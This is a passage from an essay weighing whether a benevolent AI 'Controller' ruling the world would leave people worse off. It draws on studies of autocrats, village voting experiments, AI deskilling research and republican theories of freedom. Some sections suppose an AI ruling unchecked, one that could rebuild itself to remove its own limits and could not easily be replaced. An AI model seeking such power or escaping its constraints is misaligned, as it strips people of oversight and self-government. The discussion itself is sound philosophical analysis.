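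Blattman and colleagues found a similar pattern in child mortality and primary school enrolment. In the year after a change from democracy to personalist autocracy, child mortality was about 0.2 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and enrolment was about 1 percent lower. The mortality difference is tiny, but it covers only what one year adds, because the study adjusts for mortality in the previous four years. Personalist regimes also had higher child mortality than institutionalised autocracies on one of the two measures that show a growth penalty. On the other measure, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

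### Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew

The argument for a benevolent despot needs only one good example, so averages across autocracies do not settle it. Its defenders usually name Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Income per person there rose from about $500 in 1965, when the city became independent, to nearly $12,000 in 1990 (in the dollars of each year). Over the same period, the number of babies who died before their first birthday fell from about 26 per thousand births to about 7. By 1990 nearly nine households in ten owned their homes, mostly flats the government had built, and the civil service was known for its honesty.

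Lee also passes the statistical test that Deng fails. Easterly and Pennings credit him with 2.1 points of growth a year, after allowing for growth in the rest of Asia and under his successors. Over thirty years, this would make a country almost 90 percent richer than under an average leader. But Hong Kong, another trading port with British law and a mostly Chinese population, went from about $700 per person to about $13,500 in the same period without him. Some of what people admire in Lee's record may be due to advantages Singapore shared with Hong Kong.

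Lee's government treated its opponents harshly. In 1963 the authorities arrested more than a hundred left-wing politicians, trade unionists and activists. The government held Chia Thye Poh, a former opposition member of parliament, without trial from 1966 to 1989. It tightened its control over newspapers, and in 1969 it abolished trial by jury, which Mill had valued as a way to educate citizens. Lee's People's Action Party won every seat in four general elections in a row.

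Several checks remained, however:

- **Elections.** Singapore went on holding them, and the party counted the votes honestly enough to be embarrassed by them. In 1984 the government began giving the children of mothers with university degrees priority for school places, because Lee worried that educated women were having too few children. At the election that December, the party's share of the vote fell by 13 points, and the government dropped the scheme the next year.
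- **Courts.** Businesses could rely on English commercial law, with a final appeal to judges in London. The courts gave the opposition much less protection. In 1988 the London judges said that the opposition leader J. B. Jeyaretnam had suffered a grievous injustice, and the government then restricted such appeals.
- **Open trade.** The city had almost no natural resources and lived by trade and foreign investment. If Lee had seized factories or broken contracts, the companies could have moved elsewhere.
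- **Emigration.** Educated people could leave, and by the late 1980s enough of them were leaving for Lee to worry about it in public.

Lee was not clearly a Controller, because voters had the legal power to remove him, although he made it dangerous to organise an alternative. His party also had capable ministers and an orderly way of choosing leaders, and Blattman and colleagues treat Singapore as an institutionalised autocracy. The case shows that people can become rich, healthy and well housed with very little agency, but we can't tell from it what Lee would have done if they had had none.

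The school scheme is evidence that Lee would have governed less well without elections, though nobody can test this. He was sincere and unusually able, but the scheme came from a mistaken idea of the good, and voters made him give it up without removing him from office. Other mistakes lasted longer. From 1972 the government pressed families to stop at two children, and it did not reverse the policy until 1987, about ten years after the birth rate had fallen too low to keep the population steady.

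Hong Kong is in some ways the harder case, because its people could not vote on their governor at all. But the governor answered to an elected government in London, and his subjects could do business elsewhere or leave. The rulers of both cities faced some outside pressure, while a Controller of the whole world would face none.

### Reading intentions from results

These studies measure growth, not benevolence, and people infer the ruler's motives from it. Rizio and Skali admit that they cannot tell from their data whether an autocrat wants the best for his people or promotes growth because it keeps him in power. They treat their count of successful autocrats as an upper limit on the number of benevolent ones, which would be right only if benevolence guaranteed success. Julius Nyerere of Tanzania lived modestly, gave up the presidency voluntarily in 1985 and is widely regarded as sincere.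 But in the 1970s his government moved millions of farmers into planned villages, often by force, and food production suffered. A study of growth would count him among the failures, though he is a better example of a benevolent autocrat than many who succeeded.

The opposite mistake, calling an autocrat benevolent because his country prospered, is more common. Benevolent autocrats will then always seem to bring prosperity, whatever the facts are. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to judge intentions before knowing the results, from evidence such as the rulers' private wealth, treatment of critics and response to failed policies. None of the cross-country studies described here does this.

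People also tend to start from the success stories. Easterly sorted developing countries by their growth per person from 1960 to 2008. He counted growth above 4 percent a year as a big success and growth below −0.5 percent a year as a big failure.

| | Big failures | In between | Big successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 10 | 70 | 9 |
| Democracies | 0 | 12 | 1 |

Nine of the 89 autocracies, or about 10 percent, were big successes, and 10 were big failures. One of the 13 democracies was a big success, or about 8 percent, so the two systems hardly differ on this count. Autocracies made up nine of the ten big successes, but a country choosing a system of government needs to know the chance that an autocracy will succeed, not the share of successes that were autocracies. Successful autocracies are also better known. Easterly found that the *New York Times* had published about four times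 as many articles on a typical successful autocracy as on a typical failed one.

Official figures may overstate growth under autocrats. Easterly and Pennings cite research by Luis Martinez, who compared official growth with the brightness of countries' lights at night and found that autocracies systematically exaggerate their growth. When Easterly and Pennings repeated their calculations with other growth data, the list of leaders with a statistically significant effect on growth often changed.

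This evidence is about human rulers who had human advisers and nearly always had rivals to fear. Seth Herd could fairly object that it is weak evidence about a ruler who is completely secure and can consult a superintelligence. Some likely causes of poor growth under personalist rulers, such as frightened advisers and bad information, might disappear. Others might not matter, since a ruler whose machines produced everything would not need private investors' trust. So the record is not enough to estimate the odds that an AI Controller would govern well.

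The record of autocrats gives a reason to care about how an AI Controller could be replaced. The rulers with the fewest constraints had the largest effects, both good and bad, and an AI Controller would have fewer constraints than any of them. In China and Mozambique, the recovery began after the ruler died, but an AI Controller would not necessarily die.

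## What taking part does to people and to results

Growth figures record how countries did under their rulers, so researchers can't use them to tell whether people would have done better with a hand in the same decisions. To find that out, they have to keep the decision the same and change who makes it, which they can do in a laboratory and sometimes in a village.

Suppose farmers who share a canal vote on how to divide the water. They might choose a better rule than an official would have chosen. They might also obey the rule more faithfully because they chose it, even if the official would have chosen the same one. Or they might be more content, even with the same rule and the same harvest. A benevolent ruler could hope to make equally good decisions by knowing more, and to get the same obedience by enforcing the rule. But he could give people the satisfaction of deciding only by letting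 them decide, or by letting them believe they had.

### An identical rule, voted in or imposed

Farmers seem to break irrigation rules less often when they made the rules themselves. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, cite this finding from Pranab Bardhan's research, but they point out that groups that make their own rules may have had more cooperative members to begin with.

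To get round this, they put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four and had them play a game in pairs, much like the arms race between states A and B. Two students who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who did not earned 40 each. A student who took advantage of a cooperative partner earned 60 and left the partner with 10. After ten rounds the students voted on whether to fine anyone who did this, which would cut the 60 points to 48. A computer then randomly either counted a group's votes or ignored them and made the choice itself. The students were told which had happened, and they played ten more rounds.

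Among students who had voted for the fine and got it, 82 percent cooperated in the next round if their group's votes had brought it in, and 58 percent if the computer had imposed it. Both sets of students faced the same fine and were of the same kind, since all had voted for it. Students who had voted against the fine cooperated about 41 percent of the time in both cases. Across both kinds of voter, Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when students voted it in and by 36 points when the computer imposed it on similar students.

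Trust may explain part of this. Even with the fine, a student can expect to earn more by cooperating only if they are about 94 percent sure that their partner will cooperate too, and students who win a vote learn that others in their group wanted the fine. To test this, the researchers ran more sessions with 148 new students and told some of them that at least two people in their group had voted for the fine before the computer imposed it. Among the students who were told, only 62.5 percent of the fine's supporters cooperated, so the information accounts for about a fifth of the gap. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirms the result in the original data but finds no such effect in an experiment where people's earnings did not depend on anyone else's effort. Voting may therefore help mostly where people need to rely on each other, although the two experiments also differed in other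 ways.

The result is less certain for whole groups than for individuals. In groups that split two against two, cooperation averaged 52 percent when the votes counted and 44 percent when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Dal Bó and colleagues also say it is unclear whether an effect found in groups of four applies to a nation.

A ruler would also want to compare all the self-governing groups with those on which the computer imposed the fine. Many of the self-governing groups had no fine, because almost half the students voted against it. The table shows this comparison, calculated from the published figures.

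| | Cooperation in the first round after the vote | Cooperation over all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that voted the fine in | 72% | 65% |
| Groups that voted it down | 18% | 12% |
| All groups whose votes counted | 43% | 37% |
| Groups with an imposed fine | 50% | 33% |

The differences between the last two rows are too small to mean much. A ruler who imposed the better rule on everyone would have got about as much cooperation as the groups got by ruling themselves, because the extra obedience that came with voting roughly made up for the groups' worse choices. Better-informed voters might get both the better rule and the extra obedience. Students with higher maths scores were more likely to support the fine. In *Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions*, Dal Bó reports another experiment suggesting that people's support for efficient rules depends on how well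 they understand their situation.

### What people give up to keep a decision

People may also want to make their own decisions, even when doing so doesn't improve the result. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) describes an experiment in Zurich that tried to measure how much they value this. One student had the right to choose between two versions of a project and to decide how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. A second student usually preferred a different version from the first. The first student had to name the least effort she would accept from the second in return for handing over the decision. At that level of effort, she was indifferent between deciding herself and letting him decide.

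Each option amounted to a lottery with known odds and prizes. Later, the researchers showed her both lotteries again, without saying where they came from, and asked what guaranteed sum she would accept in place of each. If she had cared only about the payoffs, she would have valued the two equally. The 69 students in this role valued the lottery from handing over the decision 16.7 percent more on average. At that average, a student whose own decision was worth 100 points to her would have given it up only if handing it over was worth about 117.

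About 83 percent of the students put a positive value on control. The value was higher when the stakes were higher and when the two students' interests were closer together. That last result is a difficulty for defenders of benevolent despotism, who would expect people to mind less about handing a decision to someone who wants what they want.

The students were also deciding what somebody else would earn, so they might have been paying for power over that person. Bartling and colleagues mention Adam Smith's view that a democracy of slave owners would never abolish slavery, because the owners enjoyed domination too much. People who enjoy domination would have a reason to want to be the despot. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested this in France and Japan by separating the desire for power from the desires for independence and self-reliance. Only the desire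 for self-reliance had a significant effect.

That makes the finding more attractive but harder to apply to politics. One voter among ten million relies almost entirely on the other voters, unlike a person who decides alone and relies on herself. The experiments therefore support letting people run their own work and households more than giving them a vote. The imagined country without poverty already lets people run their private lives.

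### Village votes in Indonesia and Afghanistan

Village votes are closer to politics. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) used 49 Indonesian villages to test a different way of choosing local projects without changing the options. Each village was about to apply to a national programme for one project proposed by everyone and another proposed by women. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to choose by a vote of all adults, with only women voting on the women's project. The other 32 chose as usual, at meetings of representatives. An average of 807 people voted in each village that held a ballot, while about 48 attended a typical meeting.

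Voting made no difference to the types of general project the villages chose. Yet in the villages that voted, the share of people satisfied with the programme was 13 percentage points higher, and the share who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 points higher. These differences largely remained when Olken accounted for where the project would be and whether it was the one a person had wanted. Women became more satisfied with the women's project, but men, who had no vote on it, did not. Voting also moved the women's projects towards poorer hamlets, so the women may have liked the results as well as the process. This shift cannot explain the reaction to the general projects.

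People in the voting villages were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute to building the project. They offered more labour, but offers of money did not rise. It is unclear whether voting increased cooperation as well as contentment, because Olken surveyed villagers before any building began, and the programme went on to fund only about a quarter of the proposals. Village leaders may also have bought support. One village head persuaded a hamlet to vote for its neighbour's project by promising to lobby for a road. But villagers reported hardly any payments or campaign festivals, according to J-PAL's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods in Indonesia*, a summary by a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes.

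Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, ran a larger test in 250 Afghan villages. Half the villages chose their projects by secret ballot. In the other half, an elected council held an open meeting and then decided, so most villagers could speak about the choice but not vote on it. About half the council members spoke at these meetings, compared with one in eight of the other men and one in twenty of the women.

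The ballot weakened the village elite. In villages with meetings, the leading men's favourite project came first on the list 37 percent of the time, and the ballot reduced this by about 15 percentage points. It did not make ordinary men's favourite more likely to come first, and the researchers had not asked ordinary women which projects they preferred. Villagers were nevertheless more satisfied with their leaders and their economic situation under the ballot, even after Beath and colleagues allowed for the type of project. The increase was small, at 0.084 on an index that averages four answers, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

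*Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2017), the published version of the study, reports no systematic evidence that projects chosen by ballot had a greater impact on average, although the elite lost influence. This finding doesn't support the idea that the villagers were satisfied because they had chosen more useful projects.

Both experiments compared two ways of taking part. Neither included villages where an outsider made the choice alone, so they may understate what people would lose under a ruler who consulted nobody. But a good despot could hold votes like these, since the villagers did not set the programme's budget and could not dismiss the people who ran it. A dishonest despot could even invent the results, because voters' satisfaction depends on whether they believe their votes were counted.

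### Happiness in the Swiss cantons

Having a say may go with greater satisfaction with life as a whole, as well as with particular decisions such as the choice of a road. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer looked for this link in Switzerland, whose 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), they scored the cantons from 1 to 6 on such rights and compared the scores with interviews of more than 6,000 residents. For each extra point, the share of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction with life was about 3 percentage points higher.

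Referendums also change taxes and services, which might please even people who do not care about voting. In 2005 Frey and Stutzer therefore compared Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who lived under the same laws but mostly could not vote. Citizens appeared to gain more than foreigners did from living in a canton with easy referendums. Olken notes that this result is still hard to interpret because policies also differ between cantons. Citizens might, for example, vote for policies that suit citizens more than foreigners.

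Cultural differences between cantons are a more serious problem. French-speaking cantons tend to have weaker referendum rights than German-speaking ones, and people who speak different languages may also answer questions about happiness differently. In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (2008), David Dorn and colleagues used newer data, took account of language and religion, and found no robust link between referendum rights and life satisfaction. In 2012, Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen and Adrian Vatter also found that people in cantons with more direct democracy were no happier, though they were more satisfied with the way democracy worked.

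This is consistent with the village experiments. Having a say seems to make people think better of the decision and how it was made, but any effect on their general happiness is too small or too mixed up with culture to detect reliably. Someone who judges a government only by how happy people are would find little evidence here against a competent despot.

### Learning by doing in Sierra Leone

Mill cared less about how people feel after a vote than about how taking part in public business changes them. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) tested something close to his claim in 236 villages in Sierra Leone, a few years after the country's civil war. A programme called GoBifo, or "Move Forward", gave randomly chosen villages $4,667 each, about $100 per household, and helped them set up committees to spend it. It required one of the three signatories to each village's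 bank account to be a woman and pressed villages to include young people. Staff spent about a day a week in each village, and the programme spent roughly as much on training and oversight as on grants.

The villages ended up with better schools and latrines, more trade and more household possessions. We cannot learn much about participation from these gains, because the comparison villages received neither the committees nor the money.

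After the programme ended, the researchers watched how all the villages handled three real situations. They offered each village a grant that it had to match with its own funds, gave it a choice to make as a community, and left it to share out a valuable item. The GoBifo villages raised no more money than the others and made their decisions in much the same way. Women there were no more likely than women in the other villages to attend or speak at meetings, although many had spent years managing projects.

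This null result is convincing because Casey and colleagues committed in advance to the outcomes they would examine. They show that by picking among their results afterwards, they could have drawn two opposite conclusions about the programme, both wrong. But four years may have been too short for effects to appear. *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, a follow-up eleven years after the programme began, reports modest positive effects on local institutions.

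Mill could also reply that the villagers never had much power to practise using. Chiefs kept as much control over the new committees as they had over similar bodies elsewhere. Casey and colleagues contrast this with India, where the law reserves some seats on village councils for women and lower castes. Those councils control real budgets, and researchers found that reserving seats changed how the councils spent them. If the reply is right, a Controller could not educate its people merely by putting them on committees.

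### Juries, elections and factory meetings

Better evidence for Mill comes from the workplace. In *Participatory Practices at Work Change Attitudes and Behavior Toward Societal Authority and Justice* (2020), Sherry Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied 1,924 workers in a Chinese factory and an American university. They randomly chose some work groups to hold a 20-minute weekly meeting for six weeks, in which the supervisor stepped aside and workers discussed problems and goals. The other groups kept their usual meetings. A month later, workers from the participatory groups were less deferential to authority in general and more willing to take part in political and family decisions.

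These results are mostly self-reported, and a month is a short time. Still, the experiment supports Mill's view that habits learned in one place spread to others, and his warning that a despot who lets people think for themselves will face more criticism. It also suggests that some of this training can take place outside government, which is consistent with Mill's account of peasant farmers.

Mill hoped that jury service would make people better at weighing interests other than their own. *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (2008), by John Gastil and colleagues, tested whether jurors also vote more, which is a small part of what he expected. It matched the court records of more than 13,000 American jurors with their voting records. Jurors do not control whether a defendant pleads guilty at the last minute, so those who deliberate should be fairly similar to those sent home early. Among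 people who had seldom voted before, those who deliberated in criminal trials voted somewhat more often afterwards. The study found no such change among people who already voted regularly, or from civil trials in general. Nobody measured whether the jurors had become better at weighing other people's interests.

Voting seems to make people more likely to vote again but to change little else about them. Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Ron Shachar encouraged randomly chosen residents of New Haven to vote in 1998, and reported in *Voting May Be Habit-Forming* (2003) that these people were also more likely to vote the next year. In an experiment that Peter Loewen, Henry Milner and Bruce Hicks described in 2008, students in Quebec who would lose money if they did not vote learned little or nothing more about politics than students who faced no penalty. John Holbein and colleagues combined new evidence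 with earlier studies in *Is Voting Transformative?* and found that voting had at most small effects on people's wider attitudes and behaviour.

The Indonesian votes fit this pattern. According to J-PAL, people in the voting villages were 40 percent more likely to know which general project their village had chosen and where it would be. Yet Olken found that they were no more likely to have discussed village development with anyone. So the evidence is weak for Mill's claim that occasional voting improves people's minds, and somewhat stronger for his view that deliberating with others does. This would not have surprised Mill, who thought a vote every few years did little for people who had no other public work.

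### What happens to skills that people hand to AI

Mill's comparison of the mind to a muscle also implies that people lose abilities they stop using. Researchers have begun to test this with AI, and the clearest sign so far comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they still did without it a few months afterward.

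The study compares two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Experiments avoid that weakness, but researchers have used them more to study learning a skill than losing one. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with their maths practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems than pupils with only their books, but scored 17 percent lower than them on a later exam without the chatbot. A second chatbot, which gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers, improved practice results even more and did almost no harm to exam scores.

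Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with unfamiliar software tools. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 percent for those without one, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who only had it write the code, although they may already have been keener to learn.

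These studies concern technical skills over weeks or months, and none tests whether people become worse at judging public questions. Losing a skill also does not always matter, since patients do not need doctors who can find the growths unaided if a machine always finds them. But people would need to keep their judgement to notice that an AI Controller was governing badly, or to take over from it. The hints that protected the Turkish pupils suggest that a Controller could help people without weakening them, as long as it left them to work out the answers.

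## Whether agency matters in itself

Suppose a Controller knows what people need, has the right idea of the good, never stops serving them, and keeps their judgement sharp by giving them hints instead of answers. Every objection about results then fails, and only the no-loss premise is still in dispute. Some critics reject that premise because they think self-government is part of a good life, as friendship is. Others think that living at someone's mercy is bad even if that person is kind, or that a ruler can do everything well and still have no right to rule.

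### What a contented subject could be missing

Hedonists, who think only pleasant experience makes a life go well, have to accept the no-loss premise. If a life goes well when people get what they want, whether they lose anything by having no say depends on their desires, which a ruler can influence. *Well-Being*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an orphan raised in a monastery who turns down work outside as a cook or a gardener because he doesn't know what either life would be like, although one of them might have suited him better. Some philosophers therefore count only the desires a person would have if he knew all the facts. But on the version the entry recommends, satisfying a desire benefits people only if they actually have it. A woman who has never thought about voting then loses nothing by not having a vote, even if she would want one if she understood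 what voting was like. A despot could therefore protect his people from loss by keeping them incurious, which is a good reason to doubt this account.

An objective list of good things may include autonomy, in the sense of living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. But people in the imagined country without poverty choose their own work, homes and spouses, so they may already have this kind of autonomy. To show that they lose something by having no say, a defender of self-government has to count self-government as a separate good, or argue that nobody fully runs her own life while someone else makes the rules she lives under.

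Critics call such lists elitist because they count things as good for people even if those people neither want nor enjoy them. Some philosophers answer that the things on the list benefit only people who want or enjoy them. But then the case against the good despot fails, because most of his subjects do not want a say.

### The experience machine

Many philosophers reject hedonism because of a thought experiment. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes on their brains, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. In a later book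 he added that few of us would want our children to have a happy life that depended on deception, with friends who sneered behind their backs and a spouse who was secretly unfaithful.

In a survey by Dan Weijers, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes, 84 percent said they would not plug in to Nozick's machine. But people also tend to prefer whatever situation they are already in, which psychologists call status quo bias. To test whether this explained the refusals, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, told students that they had been living in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. Only 13 percent chose reality when it meant a maximum-security prison, and only about half did even when it meant life as a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that our reaction to Nozick's machine is not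 evidence that we value contact with reality.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that these students had the opposite bias, because for them the machine was the status quo. Weijers used a better test, asking people whether a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality should choose the machine or reality for the rest of it. About 55 percent said the machine. But the stranger had been much happier there, and Rowland pointed out that people might value reality and still think the extra happiness was worth more. When Rowland repeated the survey with both lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality.

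Rowland's survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious mistake. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 respondents wrote that it made no difference. A bigger problem is that Boris lost nothing by choosing reality, so even someone 99 percent sure that only pleasure counts should choose it in case they are wrong. Hedonists can also argue that people enjoy life more if they care about things other than pleasure, so we would have these intuitions even if hedonism were true.

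Together, the surveys suggest that most people care to some extent whether their experiences are real, but that many would give up reality for enough happiness. This is some evidence against hedonism, and so against the easiest defence of the no-loss premise. It is not yet evidence that people need a say in government, because the inhabitants of the imagined country already live in the real world, and their friends and novels are real.

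### When a kind guardian counts the votes

A closer test would leave everything real except people's influence on politics. Suppose two countries each hold a referendum on building a flood barrier. In both, a woman named Maria spends a year knocking on doors, 52 percent of ten million voters say yes, and the barrier saves the same lives. In one country, the votes decide the matter. In the other, a kind guardian has already decided to build the barrier and would have announced a yes however people voted, but nobody ever finds this out.

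Nozick briefly considers a similar case, a "result machine" that produces in the world any result its user would have produced. He finds such machines disturbing because they live our lives for us.

A hedonist has to say that Maria's life is equally good in both countries. If she wanted only the barrier, she also gets what she wanted in both. But if she wanted to help win it, she gets what she wanted only in the country where the votes count. Someone who thinks achievement is good in itself will also say that she loses something in the guardian's country, even though she will never miss it.

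The loss may be small. Maria's side won by 400,000 votes, so neither her own vote nor those of the few hundred people she persuaded made a difference in either country. But in the honest country, she had a share in something that people did together. A singer in a choir of two hundred has a similar share, even though the audience would not notice if she stopped singing. She would still have reason to be upset if she learned that the microphones had been off and the audience had heard a recording.

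The guardian has also lied to Maria, which many people would think wrong whatever they thought of self-government. To separate the lie from the lack of self-government, we can imagine a third country where the guardian openly tells people that their votes are only advice, and most of them do not mind. This guardian is much closer to a good despot. Maria now knows that she is trying to persuade a ruler, and succeeding would be an achievement too. People who find the third country far less disturbing than the second were objecting mainly to the lie. Anyone who would still rather live in the first thinks self-government is worth something, but they give up nothing by choosing it, so their preference doesn't show how much.

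That makes the no-loss premise false on some accounts of well-being, but it does not show that the loss would outweigh the benefits of a good despot's rule. If real elections produced worse flood barriers and people drowned, few would think Maria's share in a joint decision mattered more than their lives.

In another possible case, a guardian counts the votes honestly and plans to step in only if people choose something disastrous, which they never do. Maria's side really wins, and nobody cheats her of her achievement, but the result stands only because the guardian allows it.

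### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this alone makes people unfree. He defines freedom as non-domination, the absence of arbitrary power over a person. He counts power as arbitrary unless something forces its holder to follow the avowed interests of the people it affects.

Some philosophers hold a view they call republican, after the Roman idea that a free person is one who has no master. Their standard example is a slave whose master is kind. The master never stops her from doing anything, but he still dominates her, because he could stop her and nobody would prevent it. By contrast, a state that taxes a citizen interferes with her but does not dominate her if she and others control the tax law. By this standard, even a benevolent ruler who never has to intervene dominates everyone in his country.

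Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think an older idea of freedom, as the absence of interference, explains what is wrong with the slave's position. They argue that we should count the combinations of actions open to a person as well as the single actions. Suppose the slave may visit the market and may tell her master what she thinks of him, but would lose the trip if she told him. A free woman can do both, either one alone, or neither, which gives her four combinations. The slave has only three because she can't do both. Someone who must flatter her master to get what she wants is therefore less free, even if he never refuses her anything.

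Carter and Kramer also argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is. Other things being equal, a person under somebody's arbitrary power is more likely to suffer interference than someone who is not, and they think this explains her fear and insecurity. As the philosopher Goldwater notes, they accept that this makes the slave's unfreedom a matter of likelihood, and a fact about how masters happen to behave. Pettit rejects this explanation, and thinks the slave would be unfree however her master was likely to behave.

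### One percent and ten percent

A numerical example shows how the two views differ. Suppose a very mild master has a 1 percent chance of blocking each of a woman's plans, and a democratic government has a 10 percent chance. If only the probability of being blocked counts, and her plans are equally important, she is freer as the master's slave than under the government.

Republicans answer that the government blocks ten plans under laws that she and her fellow citizens control. She wanted to build over a public footpath, for instance, and the law that stopped her also protects the paths she walks on. The master blocked only one plan, but all hundred depended on his permission, and he could have stopped them all if his mood had changed.

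This answer works only if she really shares control of the laws. If she belongs to a religious minority and the majority votes to close its temples, her one vote gives her little protection. The political theorist Thomas Simpson has made a related argument that republican freedom is impossible, because a people strong enough to control the state is also strong enough to dominate each of its members. Lovett and Pettit reply in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that a group that might gang up on someone dominates her only if its members know one another's intentions and have an obvious way to act together. *Positive and Negative Liberty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that many large groups still meet this test. Carter, who wrote the entry with Ilkin Huseynli, is a party to the dispute, although the entry describes it as unresolved.

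Republicans also have to say how secure a person must be to count as free. If freedom required that nobody could possibly interfere, nobody would be free, because any passer-by could stab us. Pettit therefore requires only that nobody could interfere with impunity. But the threat of punishment doesn't always protect people, since some are murdered by killers who then go to prison. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a retired Soviet general who had secretly kept control of a nuclear missile. It sounds odd to say that the general makes everyone less free, though he certainly makes them less safe.

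In 2019 Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett proposed a way to decide which threats we may ignore when judging whether someone is free. Suppose everyone learned for certain that a particular husband would never bully his wife. In a society that lets husbands rule their wives, people would then treat her differently. Employers might start offering her work, for example. The news would change nothing in a society that expects husbands to leave their wives alone, so by their test his power to bully her there is ignorable and she is free. Critics answer that we can ignore a threat only when it is very unlikely, so the test still depends on probability.

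In a Controller's early years, people would speak and invest much more freely if they had proof that it was benevolent, so by Ingham and Lovett's test it dominates them. After three centuries of good government, the same proof might not change anyone's behaviour. The test would then imply that the people had become free, although the Controller could still do anything it liked to them. Republicans should find that hard to accept, but if they reject the test, they lose their best account of which threats count.

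With human rulers, Carter and Kramer could usually agree with Pettit in practice, because kings with absolute power were seldom reliable. A well-made machine might be the first ruler with only a tiny chance of abusing its power. Republicans would still distinguish a machine that *will not* abuse people from one that *cannot*, for instance because it controls no police and has no means of acquiring any. The machine that cannot abuse people does not dominate them in that respect. But if it could rebuild itself whenever it chose, it could remove its own limits, and people would again depend on its choosing not to abuse them.

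### Why knowing best may not be enough

A ruler who makes everyone better off and frightens nobody may still have no right to give orders. As *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains, the philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that people have authority because they know more. A dentist may be certain that you should stop eating sweets, but that doesn't entitle her to take them from you. Estlund thinks power over people needs a justification that all of them could reasonably accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. An AI could settle some of that disagreement by forecasting floods better than anyone else, but it would have a harder time showing that it was an expert on how much liberty to give up for safety.

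Steingrüber and Baum (2025), by contrast, argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that if we were certain which rules were right, we could justify imposing them by showing that they were right. Because we are not certain, the rules need some other justification, and giving everyone affected a say in them might provide it. The case for giving people a say would then depend on our uncertainty, which a superintelligence might remove. But the dentist is already certain about the sweets, and she still has no right to take them. Being right about what people should do seems to justify telling them, but making them do it needs a further argument.

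The political scientist Robert Dahl had a more practical objection to guardianship, or rule by a class of people with superior knowledge. Guardians would have to know what is good and how to achieve it, and be virtuous enough to use their power for everyone's benefit. Dahl thought these demands were practically impossible to meet, and that no group had ever shown that it met them. A superintelligence might meet the demand for knowledge. In that case, as Rost observes, critics of guardianship can no longer rely on human limitations and need an argument like Estlund's.

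Jason Brennan, who doubts that including more voters corrects their mistakes, argues that people subject to voters' decisions have a right to competent decision-makers. He compares voters to a jury. If a jury convicts someone without listening to the evidence, the defendant has a right not to suffer the punishment, and voters also impose high-stakes decisions on people who cannot refuse them. Estlund objects to the claim that experts may rule just because they are experts, but Brennan avoids this objection because he claims only that the incompetent may not rule. Still, showing that one group has no right to rule doesn't show that another group has that right. A defender of the good despot would also have to go much further than Brennan, whose own proposals, such as extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge, would leave power with many people, who could still remove their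 leaders.

### Equals under a machine

Defenders of democracy can accept that experts exist and that voters are often wrong. Thomas Christiano argues that a government must treat people as equals in a way that they can recognise. People's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests. If one citizen has the final word when people disagree, everyone else can see that their interests and opinions count for less. An equal vote publicly gives each person the same standing. Daniel Viehoff bases the authority of democratic decisions on the value of relationships between equals, such as friendship. If one of two friends always decided what they did together, something would be wrong with the friendship even if she chose well.

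Both arguments are strong against a king, because he is a human being who has placed himself above the rest, but weaker against an AI Controller that answers to nobody. Under such an AI, no citizen would have power over any other, and billionaires and cleaners alike would have no say. If equality among people is what matters, an AI might provide more of it than any democracy has.

A defender of Christiano can reply that people would have to recognise that the machine treated them equally, and they might be unable to tell whether it gave their interests less weight than their neighbours'. If a few developers chose the machine's values, their opinions about how to live would also govern everyone long after the developers had given up control. And if a few people still controlled the machine, the egalitarian objection would apply as fully as it does to a king.

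### Authority as a service

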